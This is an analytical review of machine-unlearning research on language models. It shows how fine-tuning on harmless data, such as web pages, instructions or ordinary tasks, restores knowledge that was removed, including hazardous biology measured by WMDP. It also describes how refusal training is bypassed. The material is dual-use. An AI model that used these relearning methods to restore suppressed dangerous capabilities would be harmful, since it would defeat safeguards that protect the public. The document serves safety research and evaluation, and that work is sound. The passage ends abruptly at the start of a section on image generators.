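# Return of unlearned knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless data

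## What is unlearning, and how would we notice that the knowledge had come back?

Machine unlearning means editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen material. Researchers first studied it for privacy, because data-protection law in Europe and California gives people a right to deletion, and a model may have memorized data that a database has already deleted. More recently they have applied it to language models that hold knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The edit is often fragile. Several groups have found that further training on harmless data without the forgotten material, such as web text, instruction data or school mathematics, brings back part or nearly all of the missing knowledge. This training is called benign fine-tuning, and the resulting return of knowledge is called benign relearning.

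### Weights, and why developers edit them

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer passes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The loss measures the remaining error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of text with a particular purpose, such as following instructions or answering a company's customers. The model's knowledge is spread over the weights, not stored as separate documents that someone could delete.

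The obvious way to remove unwanted knowledge is to delete the material whose influence the developer wants gone, called the forget set, from the training text and pretrain again. This would produce the reference model, which never saw the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treat this as the best method in principle but often intractable in practice, because it means repeating pretraining. Filtering more carefully the first time helps only to a limited extent. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, judge it nearly impossible to remove every dangerous passage from such large corpora.

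Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous questions, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that unlearning offers more protection, because a jailbroken model cannot output knowledge it lacks. They were thinking mainly of models that people use through a company's interface, and they conceded that their method does not prevent relearning once the weights are public.

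How practical unlearning is depends on what must be removed. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most workable use, because the developer can identify the specific records. Hazardous knowledge is harder to delimit. Much of it is also useful to doctors and network defenders, and a model may be able to reconstruct some of it from the harmless science that remains.

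### The objective and three ways to meet it

Most unlearning methods are themselves a kind of fine-tuning. They start from the original model and minimize a sum of two terms, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, give as the standard form:

total loss = forget loss on F + γ × retain loss on R

F is the forget set, R is the retain set, which preserves what the model should still know, and γ ≥ 0 sets how much weight preservation gets. Without the second term, the optimizer can lower the first by ruining the model altogether.

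For hazardous biology, Li and colleagues built F from scientific papers related to their test questions and used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as R. They had also gathered a retain set of harmless biology but didn't use it, because their method worked better when R was quite unlike F. With similar text, the retain term risked teaching the forgotten material again. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the same test suite's papers as F and WikiText as R.

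The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Here, p is the probability that the model being trained gives to a piece of forget-set text, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it.

**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards. Ordinary training minimizes −log p, so gradient ascent minimizes

forget loss = average of log p over F

and thereby raises the model's error on the forget set. The trouble is that log p has no floor. Each halving of p lowers the loss by the same amount, and the push on the weights does not weaken for text that the model has already stopped predicting. Zhang and colleagues watched the consequence on TOFU, a test in which a model first learns invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors and must then forget some of them. With gradient ascent alone, general ability soon fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish.

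**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is their repair. It borrows from preference training, which gives a model pairs of answers and raises the better one over the worse, and it keeps only the worse half, with forget-set text in that role:

forget loss = average of (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) over F

Here β is a positive constant. The gradient of NPO equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). With β = 1 this factor is 1 at the start, about 0.18 once p has fallen to a tenth of p₀, and about 0.02 at a hundredth, so the updates shrink as the text becomes improbable. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. In a simple logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting values linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and only logarithmically under NPO. NPO still needs the retain term for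 broad subjects. When Łucki and colleagues first applied plain NPO to hazardous knowledge, their models quickly broke down.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the model's interior. Text passes through a model layer by layer, and at each layer every token has a list of numbers attached to it, its activations. Call these h in the model under training and h₀ in the original. At one chosen layer RMU uses

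forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the tokens of F

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the tokens of R

where u is a random vector of length one and c a positive number that scales it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes c·u as a target that the developer fixes in advance. So RMU pushes dangerous text towards one arbitrary point and holds everything else where it was. Łucki and colleagues report that the result behaves much like a switch: once a hazardous concept turns up in a prompt, the activations of all the tokens after it are distorted, and the model tends to write nonsense.

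Later papers credit RMU to Li and colleagues, whose paper also describes a similar method called CUT. CUT derives its target from the difference between the activations for a prompt about a novice and a prompt about an expert, whereas RMU uses a random vector. CUT computes its loss at one layer and changes the weights of only three layers.

### Testing what is gone and what is left

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues released with their method. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions test precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous facts themselves would help attackers. To check that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge itself, the team withheld 122 biology questions it considered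 too sensitive to publish. Its models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

Li and colleagues regard a low score on the proxy as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a plan. The reference model would not necessarily score 25% either, because a model that had never seen the forget set might still rule out some wrong options with general biology. This is hard to check because it would take the second pretraining run that unlearning is meant to avoid. Comparisons between papers also need some care, because Li and colleagues count 1,520 biology questions, while the set that Łucki and colleagues used has 1,273.

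A method can reach 25% on WMDP by ruining the model, so researchers also report a second score, usually on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and modify), CUT lowered the WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, the college biology score held up, but the scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set, dropped a great deal.

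Some authors turn the WMDP score around. Forget quality, in the sense of Wang and colleagues, is one minus accuracy on the forget test, so a model at 29.3% accuracy has a forget quality of 70.7%. A model that guesses ends up near 75%, and that is about the most one should hope for. Getting far fewer than a quarter of the answers right takes either some knowledge of which option to avoid or a failure to answer at all. (Zhang and colleagues use the same term for something else, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one.)

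### When a model does not answer

The way a test handles missing answers can change the score by more than many of the differences between methods. Li and colleagues and Łucki and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and count the most probable letter as the model's choice, even if the model would have written a refusal or gibberish. A model scored this way always gives an answer, and it scores near 25% if it has to guess.

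In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) count unanswered questions as wrong and list accuracy on the answered questions separately. Their Zephyr model with RMU scored 14.6% on WMDP biology and 39.1% on the questions it answered, which implies that it answered a little over a third of them. Łucki and colleagues reported 29.9% for Zephyr with RMU, although, judging by their descriptions, both teams seem to have used the copy that Li and colleagues released. Other models fell further. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 3.0% after LLMU, a method built on gradient ascent. It answered roughly one question in twenty and got 59.4% of those right, but they may have been the easier ones, so this figure doesn't estimate what it knew overall. Doshi and Stickland also tuned their unlearning runs until accuracy fell below 20%. A model that guesses would usually score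 above that, so the tuning favoured models that leave questions unanswered.

Counting silence as an error describes what a user would see, while reading off the letters comes closer to measuring what the model can still tell. But if silence counts as an error, a score of 3% can rise to 25% without the model recovering any biology, because picking letters at random is enough to score 25%.

### Measuring the return

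Papers start from different models and unlearn to different depths, so a raw gain in points means little across studies. A more comparable figure is the recovered share, the part of the lost accuracy that fine-tuning restores:

recovered share = (after fine-tuning − after unlearning) / (original − after unlearning)

Suppose a model scores 65% on WMDP biology, 30% after unlearning, and 51% after fine-tuning on cooking recipes. The recovered share is (51 − 30) / (65 − 30) = 21/35, or 60%. If the examiner had counted missing answers as errors and scored the unlearned model at 10%, the recovered share would be 41/55, or about 75%. Recovered shares are therefore comparable only if every unlearned model was scored the same way.

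The share is also less stable when unlearning had little to remove. In Li and colleagues' results for Zephyr, the drop was about 36 points in biology and 18 in cybersecurity, so one point of noise after fine-tuning shifts the share by about 3 points in biology and nearly 6 in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on biology for this reason.

A high recovered share can mean that the old knowledge came back or that the new data taught it to the model again. The second explanation is less plausible the less related the fine-tuning data are to the forgotten material.

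| Fine-tuning data | Example | What the data could teach about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of the forget set | Papers from the WMDP biology forget set | The tested facts themselves |
| Other facts from the same field | Hazardous facts that give no clue to the ones in the test | Neighbouring facts and the style of the questions |
| Harmless text on the same topic | General biology papers | Vocabulary and background |
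| Unrelated text | Web pages, news, school mathematics | Next to nothing |

Fine-tuning on samples of the forget set is the least surprising way to restore unlearned knowledge, and researchers usually call it a relearning attack. A cleverer test is to fine-tune the model on other facts from the same field. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) follow a design by Deeb and Roger. They unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune on 80% of them and test the model on the other 20%, splitting the set so that one part reveals as little as possible about the other. One of their sets contains dates of twentieth-century events, where knowing one date hardly helps with the next. In both cases, the person doing the training already has some of the forgotten material and usually wants the rest back. Benign relearning involves fine-tuning on harmless text about the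 same topic or on unrelated text, by someone who may not want the knowledge back or even know that anything was unlearned.

The line between those two is less clean than the table suggests, and papers do not always follow it when they label their data. Łucki and colleagues obtained their best-known result with "unrelated" examples from the WMDP retain set, which shares no documents with the forget set, but its biology portion is still biology text. They also used WikiText, which is more distant, but Li and colleagues had used it as the retain set when they unlearned the model, so RMU had already held the activations on that text in place. Doshi and Stickland used OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. Wang and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems and news articles, among other tasks. Under their measurable criterion, a task is unrelated if fine-tuning on it moves the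 weights in a direction with almost no similarity to the one that the forget set produces. Evidence from such distant data is easier to interpret, because general biology could in principle help a model work out some of the answers anew.

### Suppression and erasure

An unlearned model that scores 25% on WMDP may have had its knowledge either suppressed or erased. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, but the model no longer expresses it. Erased knowledge is no longer in the weights, and nobody could get it out again without supplying it from outside. WMDP scores alone cannot distinguish the two. Barez and colleagues think that methods based on fine-tuning typically mask capabilities rather than eliminate them, and they add that the law treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter while in a model it comes in degrees. Fine-tuning on harmless data can help distinguish suppression from erasure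 because the data contain no hazardous facts, so if training on school mathematics restores a model's knowledge of virology, that knowledge was still in the weights. A proper test of erasure also has to rule out other explanations.

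## How much comes back after training on general text or instructions?

In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on ten harmless examples and recovered most of its lost biology knowledge. They used the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. Its WMDP biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% for the original Zephyr, so it regained about 92% of the lost score (31.7 of 34.5 percentage points). Two months later, Doshi and Stickland recovered nearly all of the lost knowledge by fine-tuning on ordinary web pages, and in April 2025 a third study recovered most of a model's lost knowledge by fine-tuning on a general set of instructions. All three studies used models with seven or eight billion weights released in 2023 and 2024, so these are early findings on models that are now small and old.

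### Ten harmless examples

To test whether unlearning protects a model more deeply than refusal training does, Łucki and colleagues compared three versions of Zephyr: the RMU model, one unlearned with NPO, and one trained only to refuse. They trained the third with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method NPO adapts, to prefer a refusal over the correct answer to a hazardous question. They then fine-tuned each version on between 5 and 1,000 examples with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

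The examples came from the forget set, the retain set or WikiText. People quote the result for the retain set, which Li and colleagues assembled from general biology papers, using keywords to filter out topics that the test covers.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology after protection | After ten retain-set examples | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
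| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three versions fully recovered the biology knowledge. The ten-example runs lowered MMLU scores by less than two points, so the models regained biology knowledge with little loss of general ability.

In the ten-example runs, the models can't have learned the answers from the harmless biology papers they were trained on. The RMU model gained 31.7 points on a test of 1,273 questions, which is about 400 questions. Ten passages of at most a thousand tokens or so are too short to contain 400 answers, especially on topics that the keyword filter was meant to exclude. In the runs with 1,000 examples, general biology could have helped with some questions, but by then the RMU model had little left to regain.

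The comparison between RMU and NPO is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning examples differed. The RMU model was fine-tuned on running text, while the NPO and DPO models were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions with the right answer filled in, which a language model had written from the same papers. Łucki and colleagues had also used questions of this kind to suppress the knowledge, so ten solved questions about harmless biology are unrelated to the forgotten material in subject but closely related to it in form. This should have made NPO easier to undo, yet the NPO model regained the knowledge more slowly than the RMU model. Łucki and colleagues took that as a sign that NPO unlearns more deeply. But their NPO model had also lost six points on MMLU, against one point for RMU. Its advantage was gone after 1,000 examples, so it would be safer to say that NPO slowed the return of the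 knowledge.

Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set itself took the RMU model to 62.4% in the best run, hardly better than ten harmless examples had done. The NPO model reached only 47.4%, less than it did with ten harmless examples. The comparison is imperfect because the numbers of examples differ, but with so few examples it seems to matter little whether the text contains anything hazardous.

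Łucki and colleagues plot a curve for WikiText, which shares less with the hazardous material than either of the other sources, but give no numbers for it in the text. The numbers supporting their claim that "unrelated" examples undo unlearning therefore come from general biology.

### Ordinary web pages

Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, instead of biology text. They ran a broader set of tests than Łucki and colleagues, covering two models (Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B) and two unlearning methods (RMU and LLMU). Their version of LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

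Their second task was to make the models forget biology as a whole. The forget set consisted of Wikipedia articles from biology categories and four levels of subcategories, and the retain set consisted of articles on subjects such as history, physics and philosophy. They left in stray articles, such as biographies of biologists, to see how well unlearning works on messy data. They measured the result with ten MMLU subjects in biology and medicine, from anatomy to virology.

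Each unlearned model then had 1,000 steps of training on web pages, which took about twenty minutes on one graphics processor.

| Forgotten subject | Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After web pages | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biology | Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% | 100% |
| | Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% | 91% |
| | Llama, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% | 103% |
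| | Llama, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% | 100% |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% | 100% |
| | Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% | 99% |
| | Llama, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% | 103% |
| | Llama, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% | 102% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Zephyr, LLMU | 42.0% | 14.3% | 41.8% | 99% |
| | Zephyr, RMU | 42.0% | 10.6% | 41.1% | 97% |
| | Llama, LLMU | 46.6% | 1.0% | 47.1% | 101% |
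| | Llama, RMU | 46.6% | 6.0% | 46.8% | 100% |

Eleven of the twelve models returned to within a point of their original score or exceeded it. Doshi and Stickland add that 100 training steps were enough for a complete recovery in most cases.

The very low scores in the middle column are partly due to the scoring, which counts unanswered questions as wrong. This exaggerates the drop but hardly affects the recovered share, because a model that returns to its original score has a share of about 100% however low it fell in between. As a check, crediting each unlearned model with a one-in-four chance on every question it skipped puts the Zephyr model with RMU at about 30% on WMDP biology after unlearning. This is close to the 29.9% that Łucki and colleagues measured, and the model's recovered share is still 98%. The lowest share in the table falls from 91% to about 87%.

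Fine-tuning also restored far more knowledge than prompting did. Doshi and Stickland tried putting five solved questions before the real one, rephrasing questions, and translating them into languages such as Hindi and Farsi. None of these prompts brought an unlearned model above 40% on any of the three tests, while a short fine-tuning run on web pages brought the same models back to 60% or more in biology.

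Some of this recovery could be general repair, since LLMU had done a lot of damage. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose on OpenWebText from 7.9 for the original Zephyr to about 30,000 after LLMU on WMDP. But the Zephyr model with RMU had a perplexity of 8.5, so it predicted web pages almost as well as the original, and it still recovered 99% of its WMDP biology. Łucki and colleagues restored this same released model with ten biology papers, so two teams using quite different harmless data brought it back to within three points of the original.

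Doshi and Stickland warn that unlearning runs are erratic, and that two versions of a model saved during the same run can differ a good deal. Each row in the table describes one chosen model, so a difference of a few points between rows probably means nothing, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on any single row.

### Instructions with answers

People who adapt a model for their own use often train it on instructions paired with good answers rather than on raw web pages. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, Klochkov (2025) unlearned a set of news articles and noticed that the model had also become worse at answering questions in general. To restore this ability, he fine-tuned it on Magpie, a general collection of about 300,000 instructions with answers, and was surprised that the model's knowledge of the articles came back too.

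He tested on MUSE-News. Its designers took BBC articles published after the release of Llama-2-7B, split them at random into a forget set and a retain set, and fine-tuned the model on both until it had memorized them. Because the articles were new to the model, they could also build a reference model by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the retain set only, which WMDP lacks.

Klochkov's method keeps a second copy of the model that slowly follows the first, and penalizes the model when its predictions on web pages differ from the copy's. This keeps each change small. The first three of the four scores measure how closely the model's wording overlaps with the correct text, from 0 to 100, and the fourth is accuracy on a sample of MMLU.

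| Test | Model that memorized everything | Reference model | After unlearning | After Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the forgotten articles | 64.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Continuing the forgotten articles word for word | 56.3 | 21.8 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| Questions about the retained articles | 55.2 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| MMLU sample | 40.0 | not measured | 33.2 | 40.8 |

On questions about the forgotten news, the recovered share is (58.1 − 40.2) / (64.2 − 40.2), or about 75%. The reference model, which never saw the articles, scores 33.1, so reading them gave the memorizing model an advantage of 31.1 points. The unlearned model kept 7.1 points of this advantage, and after the instruction training it had 25.0 points, or about 80% of it.

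Word-for-word recall, by contrast, rose only from 12.3 to 14.3, a recovered share of about 5%, and stayed below the 21.8 of a model never trained on the articles. Perhaps instruction data give a model practice in answering questions but not in continuing newspaper text. Or the unlearning may have removed more of the wording than of the facts. Klochkov's scores are compatible with both explanations. Either way, anyone who had tested only for copied passages would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning had held.

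The 75% warrants more caution than the WMDP figures. MMLU rose by almost eight points at the same time, so part of the gain may be a restored ability to answer questions in general. Klochkov judges it unlikely that Magpie overlaps with the news articles, which is plausible, but Magpie is so large that one can't argue, as with ten biology papers, that it has no room for the answers. It is also a little unclear which model he tested. He labels it as the version he unlearned for longest, but that version averaged 24.8 on questions about the forgotten articles in his main results. The 40.2 in the recovery test is much closer to the 40.0 averaged by the version he stopped earlier.

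### When the return is smaller

The results so far range from a 5% to a complete return, and the studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Unlearning | Harmless data | Amount of training | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | RMU | General biology papers | 10 examples | 92% |
| Łucki and colleagues | NPO | Quiz questions on general biology | 10 examples | 66% |
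| Łucki and colleagues | RMU and NPO | The same two kinds | 1,000 examples | about 100% |
| Doshi and Stickland | RMU and LLMU | Web pages | 1,000 steps | 91–103% |
| Klochkov | Mean teacher | Instructions with answers | Drawn from about 300,000 examples | 75% for questions, 5% for exact wording |

The amount of training accounts for part of the difference. Łucki and colleagues went through their examples three times, one at a time, so ten examples came to about thirty updates and 1,000 examples to about three thousand. NPO models had recovered less than RMU models after thirty updates but had caught up after three thousand. Most of Doshi and Stickland's models recovered within 100 steps. A recovered share below 100% after a very short run is therefore weak evidence of where a longer run would end. Short runs are common. For example, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) trains for 4 to 30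 steps, depending on the benchmark. It also reports the score from the best step, which gives higher figures than reporting the last step would.

The training method seems to matter less than one might expect. Łucki and colleagues used LoRA, which left the unlearned model's weights unchanged, and a small set of added weights trained on ten passages was enough to restore access to the biology knowledge.

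How much the fine-tuning data differ from the text used during unlearning may matter more. Unlearning studies often use WikiText as the retain set, and some use it again to test whether knowledge returns. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses separate portions of WikiText for the two purposes, so no article appears in both, but the two portions are still the same kind of text. RMU's retain loss holds the activations on such text in place, so further training on it should do little to change whatever blocks the hazardous knowledge.

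An unlearned model that stays well below its original score after training on WikiText would therefore have passed only a fairly mild test. Its knowledge could be harder to recover than the other studies suggest, or the recovery data could just be too similar to the retain set to disturb the suppression. General biology papers, by contrast, were not in RMU's retain set, and unlearning had lowered Zephyr's scores in virology, a neighbouring subject. Training on biology papers thus acts directly on an area that unlearning has distorted. This is an inference from how the loss works, and the web-page result limits it, because RMU had hardly disturbed Zephyr's handling of web pages either, yet 1,000 steps of training on them restored nearly all the unlearned knowledge.

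The researchers who rely on WikiText as a retain set do not themselves claim erasure. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* describes present methods as hiding knowledge behind a trigger, and says the same of its own remedy, which adds random noise to the model's activations on retain text during unlearning. (The paper's "recovery rate" is easy to mistake for the recovered share, because the formula is the same. It measures how much MMLU accuracy the noise restores when a word from the forget set turns up in a harmless question. For RMU and two variants the average is 66%, and there a high figure is good news.)

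### Newer and larger models

All of the recovery figures above come from Zephyr-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Research on benign relearning has been slow to move beyond these models, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, from February 2026, still uses the same three. It tests Zephyr on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, Llama-2 on one about Harry Potter, and Llama-3 on one of facts about real people. The effect appears across these subjects and in base models from different developers, which is some evidence that it isn't specific to one of them. These studies don't show whether a much larger model would recover as much, or as quickly.

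*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026) is the nearest thing to a larger-scale test. It sorts unlearned models by whether the damage falls on the target, on neighbouring knowledge, or on everything. It then runs a relearning attack on models derived from four originals, including Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, which is about four times the size of the others. Such attacks usually train on samples of the forget set, so the results are at best indirect evidence about harmless data.

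Sixteen of the attacked models regained more than five points of accuracy on the forget test. In fourteen of them, unlearning had either only partly affected the target knowledge or mostly damaged other abilities. The paper singles out a Qwen3-32B model unlearned with Adaptive RMU, a variant that scales the random target to the size of the original activations. It regained six points, although the paper had tentatively classed it as barely changed by unlearning. The Zephyr model unlearned with gradient ascent regained 16.5 points on the forget test, but its general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. The attack had partly repaired a broken model, so the gain on the forget test can't be read as a return of hazardous knowledge in particular.

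## Do ordinary fine-tuning tasks undo unlearning as a side effect?

Ordinary fine-tuning tasks do undo unlearning, though the amount varies widely. In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained unlearned models on six tasks of the kind people usually adapt language models for, such as sorting news stories or telling good reviews from bad ones. This undid about four fifths of the forgetting in a model unlearned with RMU, and between a quarter and a third in two models unlearned with NPO. In a separate test on news articles, training a model to work out what pronouns refer to brought back almost all of the wording that NPO had removed. Several image generators could also draw people and objects that researchers had removed after they were fine-tuned on harmless pictures.

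### Six tasks with no biology in them

Wang and colleagues used RMU and NPO to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, and then fine-tuned each unlearned model separately on six public datasets.

| Dataset | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems |
| AGNews | Sort news stories into four categories |
| SST-2 | Tell positive film reviews from negative ones |
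| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies another |
| WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to |
| QQP | Decide whether two questions mean the same thing |

Each run continued until task accuracy had changed by less than 1% over three epochs (passes through the data) in a row. A customer would probably stop at about the same point, so the results don't depend on an arbitrary number of steps, as they do in very short runs.

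Wang and colleagues summarize a run by averaging the forget quality a quarter of the way through, halfway through and at the end. They call this average "robust accuracy", a confusing name because a high value means the model gets the biology questions wrong. The average can also understate how much knowledge has returned by the end. If forget quality went from 0.50 to 0.40 to 0.36, the average would be 0.42, even if forget quality was 0.36 before unlearning and the customer's finished model had therefore regained everything.

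| Model and method | Forget quality before unlearning | After unlearning | Average during the six tasks | Lowest and highest task | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.41–0.42 | 81% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45–0.48 | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59–0.65 | 27% |

RMU cut Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions from 64% to 32%, and fine-tuning on the six tasks brought it back to an average of 58%. That is 26 of the 32 lost points, or 81%. The two NPO models recovered less, 5 of 16 points (31%) and 12 of 45 points (27%).

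Wang and colleagues also trained the original models on the same tasks, which is a useful control. Forget quality rose from 0.36 to 0.37 for Zephyr and from 0.28 to 0.29 for Llama. This means the original models got very slightly worse at biology, so they evidently learned no virology from the tasks.

The choice of fine-tuning task made little difference compared with the method of unlearning. The RMU model averaged 0.41 or 0.42 with every task, whether it was learning arithmetic or film reviews.

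### Why the losses differ so much

One reason is that NPO had removed less knowledge from Zephyr. The unlearned model still answered 48% of the questions correctly, so its score had fallen less than halfway from the original to the level of guessing. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the NPO model also ended with more forgetting in absolute terms, averaging 0.47 against 0.42 for RMU, although it had started 0.16 behind.

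The two edits also differed in size. Wang and colleagues ran NPO for 2,000 steps on passages of 1,024 tokens, but RMU for only 200 steps, on 800 passages of 512 tokens in batches of four. RMU also needs to change very little, because it only has to redirect the activations at one layer. A short, narrow edit is plausibly easier to disturb. Łucki and colleagues likewise found that NPO models regained their knowledge more slowly than RMU models.

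The models that recovered less of the unlearned knowledge after fine-tuning had also lost more general ability during unlearning. MMLU fell by 0.7 points for Zephyr with RMU, which recovered the largest share, by 1.5 points for Zephyr with NPO, and by 5.6 points for Llama with NPO, which recovered the smallest. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but a developer whose model resists recovery should check how much general ability it lost in unlearning.

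Llama doesn't seem unusually resistant to regaining unlearned knowledge. Doshi and Stickland's Llama-3-8B models recovered completely after fine-tuning on web pages. Wang and colleagues tested only NPO and its relatives on Llama, so their figures can't separate the model's effect from the method's.

Knowledge can still be recoverable when harmless fine-tuning brings back only a small share of it. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO version of Zephyr for one epoch on 60 samples from the forget set, its forget quality dropped from 0.52 to 0.37, almost back to the original 0.36. RMU's forget quality dropped from 0.68 to 0.36. The six harmless tasks had undone less than a third of the NPO model's forgetting.

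### What the customer would notice

The customer would notice very little, because the fine-tuning does what it is supposed to do. These are the accuracies that the three versions of Zephyr reached on the tasks themselves:

| Task | Original model | Unlearned with RMU | Unlearned with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 41.3% | 42.4% | 40.0% |
| News topics | 93.2% | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| Film-review sentiment | 95.2% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
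| Pronoun resolution | 87.3% | 87.3% | 85.2% |
| Sentence inference | 85.3% | 84.2% | 81.2% |
| Paraphrase detection | 92.8% | 92.6% | 89.7% |
| Average | 82.5% | 82.4% | 80.3% |

A company that trained the RMU model to sort news would get 93.2% accuracy, the same as the original model. Accuracy on that task would look normal throughout training, even as the model's score on hazardous biology rose back towards the original model's. The company would have to run a test such as WMDP before and after training to notice this, and it would have no reason to do so if it didn't know the model had been through unlearning.

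To a customer, the change could even look like an improvement. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the NPO model continued a passage on the epidemiology of a common virus, first with strings of symbols and, after fine-tuning, with fluent prose.

School mathematics is a possible exception. Wang and colleagues report the original Llama's accuracy as 0.75 in a column of percentages, which is almost certainly 75% written as a fraction. If so, the average they report for that model should be about 87%, not 75.0%. Even after training on mathematics, the NPO version reached only 56.5%, about 19 points below the original, though it did slightly better than the original on the other five tasks. The gap in mathematics is a trace of the unlearning, but a customer couldn't use it to tell whether the unlearning has been undone. A customer who had only the unlearned model couldn't see the gap anyway.

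### News articles and Harry Potter

Copyright differs because a publisher may care more about exact wording than about facts. Wang and colleagues repeated their six tasks on MUSE-News, the BBC articles that Klochkov also used, and on MUSE-Books, which covers the Harry Potter series. As in Klochkov's tests, the models had first memorized the material, and the scores measure overlap with the correct text.

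| Stage | News, exact wording | News, questions | Books, exact wording | Books, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| After NPO | 2.5 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Then school mathematics | 35.4 | 52.7 | 9.7 | 38.0 |
| Then news topics | 14.0 | 53.9 | 1.4 | 36.4 |
| Then film-review sentiment | 3.6 | 44.1 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Then pronoun resolution | 57.3 | 65.0 | 2.9 | 38.0 |
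| Then sentence inference | 32.5 | 48.6 | 8.6 | 33.4 |
| Then paraphrase detection | 33.5 | 54.2 | 9.6 | 31.6 |

NPO lowered exact recall of the news articles from 58.40 to 2.53, but training on WinoGrande, a pronoun resolution task, raised it to 57.27, recovering 98% of the loss. Four of the six tasks raised the NPO model's recall well above the 21.8 that Klochkov's reference model scored, so the NPO model was reproducing wording it could only have got from the articles.

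Only about 5% of exact recall had returned with Klochkov's method, but wording is evidently not always harder to restore than facts. The results for the books do follow the same pattern as his. No task restored more than a tenth of the exact wording of Harry Potter, but every task restored more than half of the ability to answer questions about it.

The news scores vary far more across tasks than the WMDP scores did, with the recovered share ranging from 2% after training on film reviews to 98% after training on pronouns. Differences in training may explain some of this. Each run stopped when its own task had converged, and Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, from a hundredfold range. The pronoun run may therefore have changed the model more. I would treat 98% as evidence that nearly complete recovery is possible, not as an estimate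 of what pronoun training usually does.

Part of the gain on questions about forgotten articles also comes from a recovered general ability to answer questions about news. NPO had lowered the news model's question-answering score on the articles it was supposed to keep from 55.2 to 36.3, and pronoun training raised it back to 54.4. Something similar may apply to the books, since a score of zero is lower than one would expect even from a model that had only come across Harry Potter on the web.

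### Erased concepts in image generators

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the prompt is left. These models can draw things their developers would prefer them not to, including real people, copyrighted characters and nudity. Researchers have built methods that erase such concepts by editing the model's weights, much as unlearning does in a language model.

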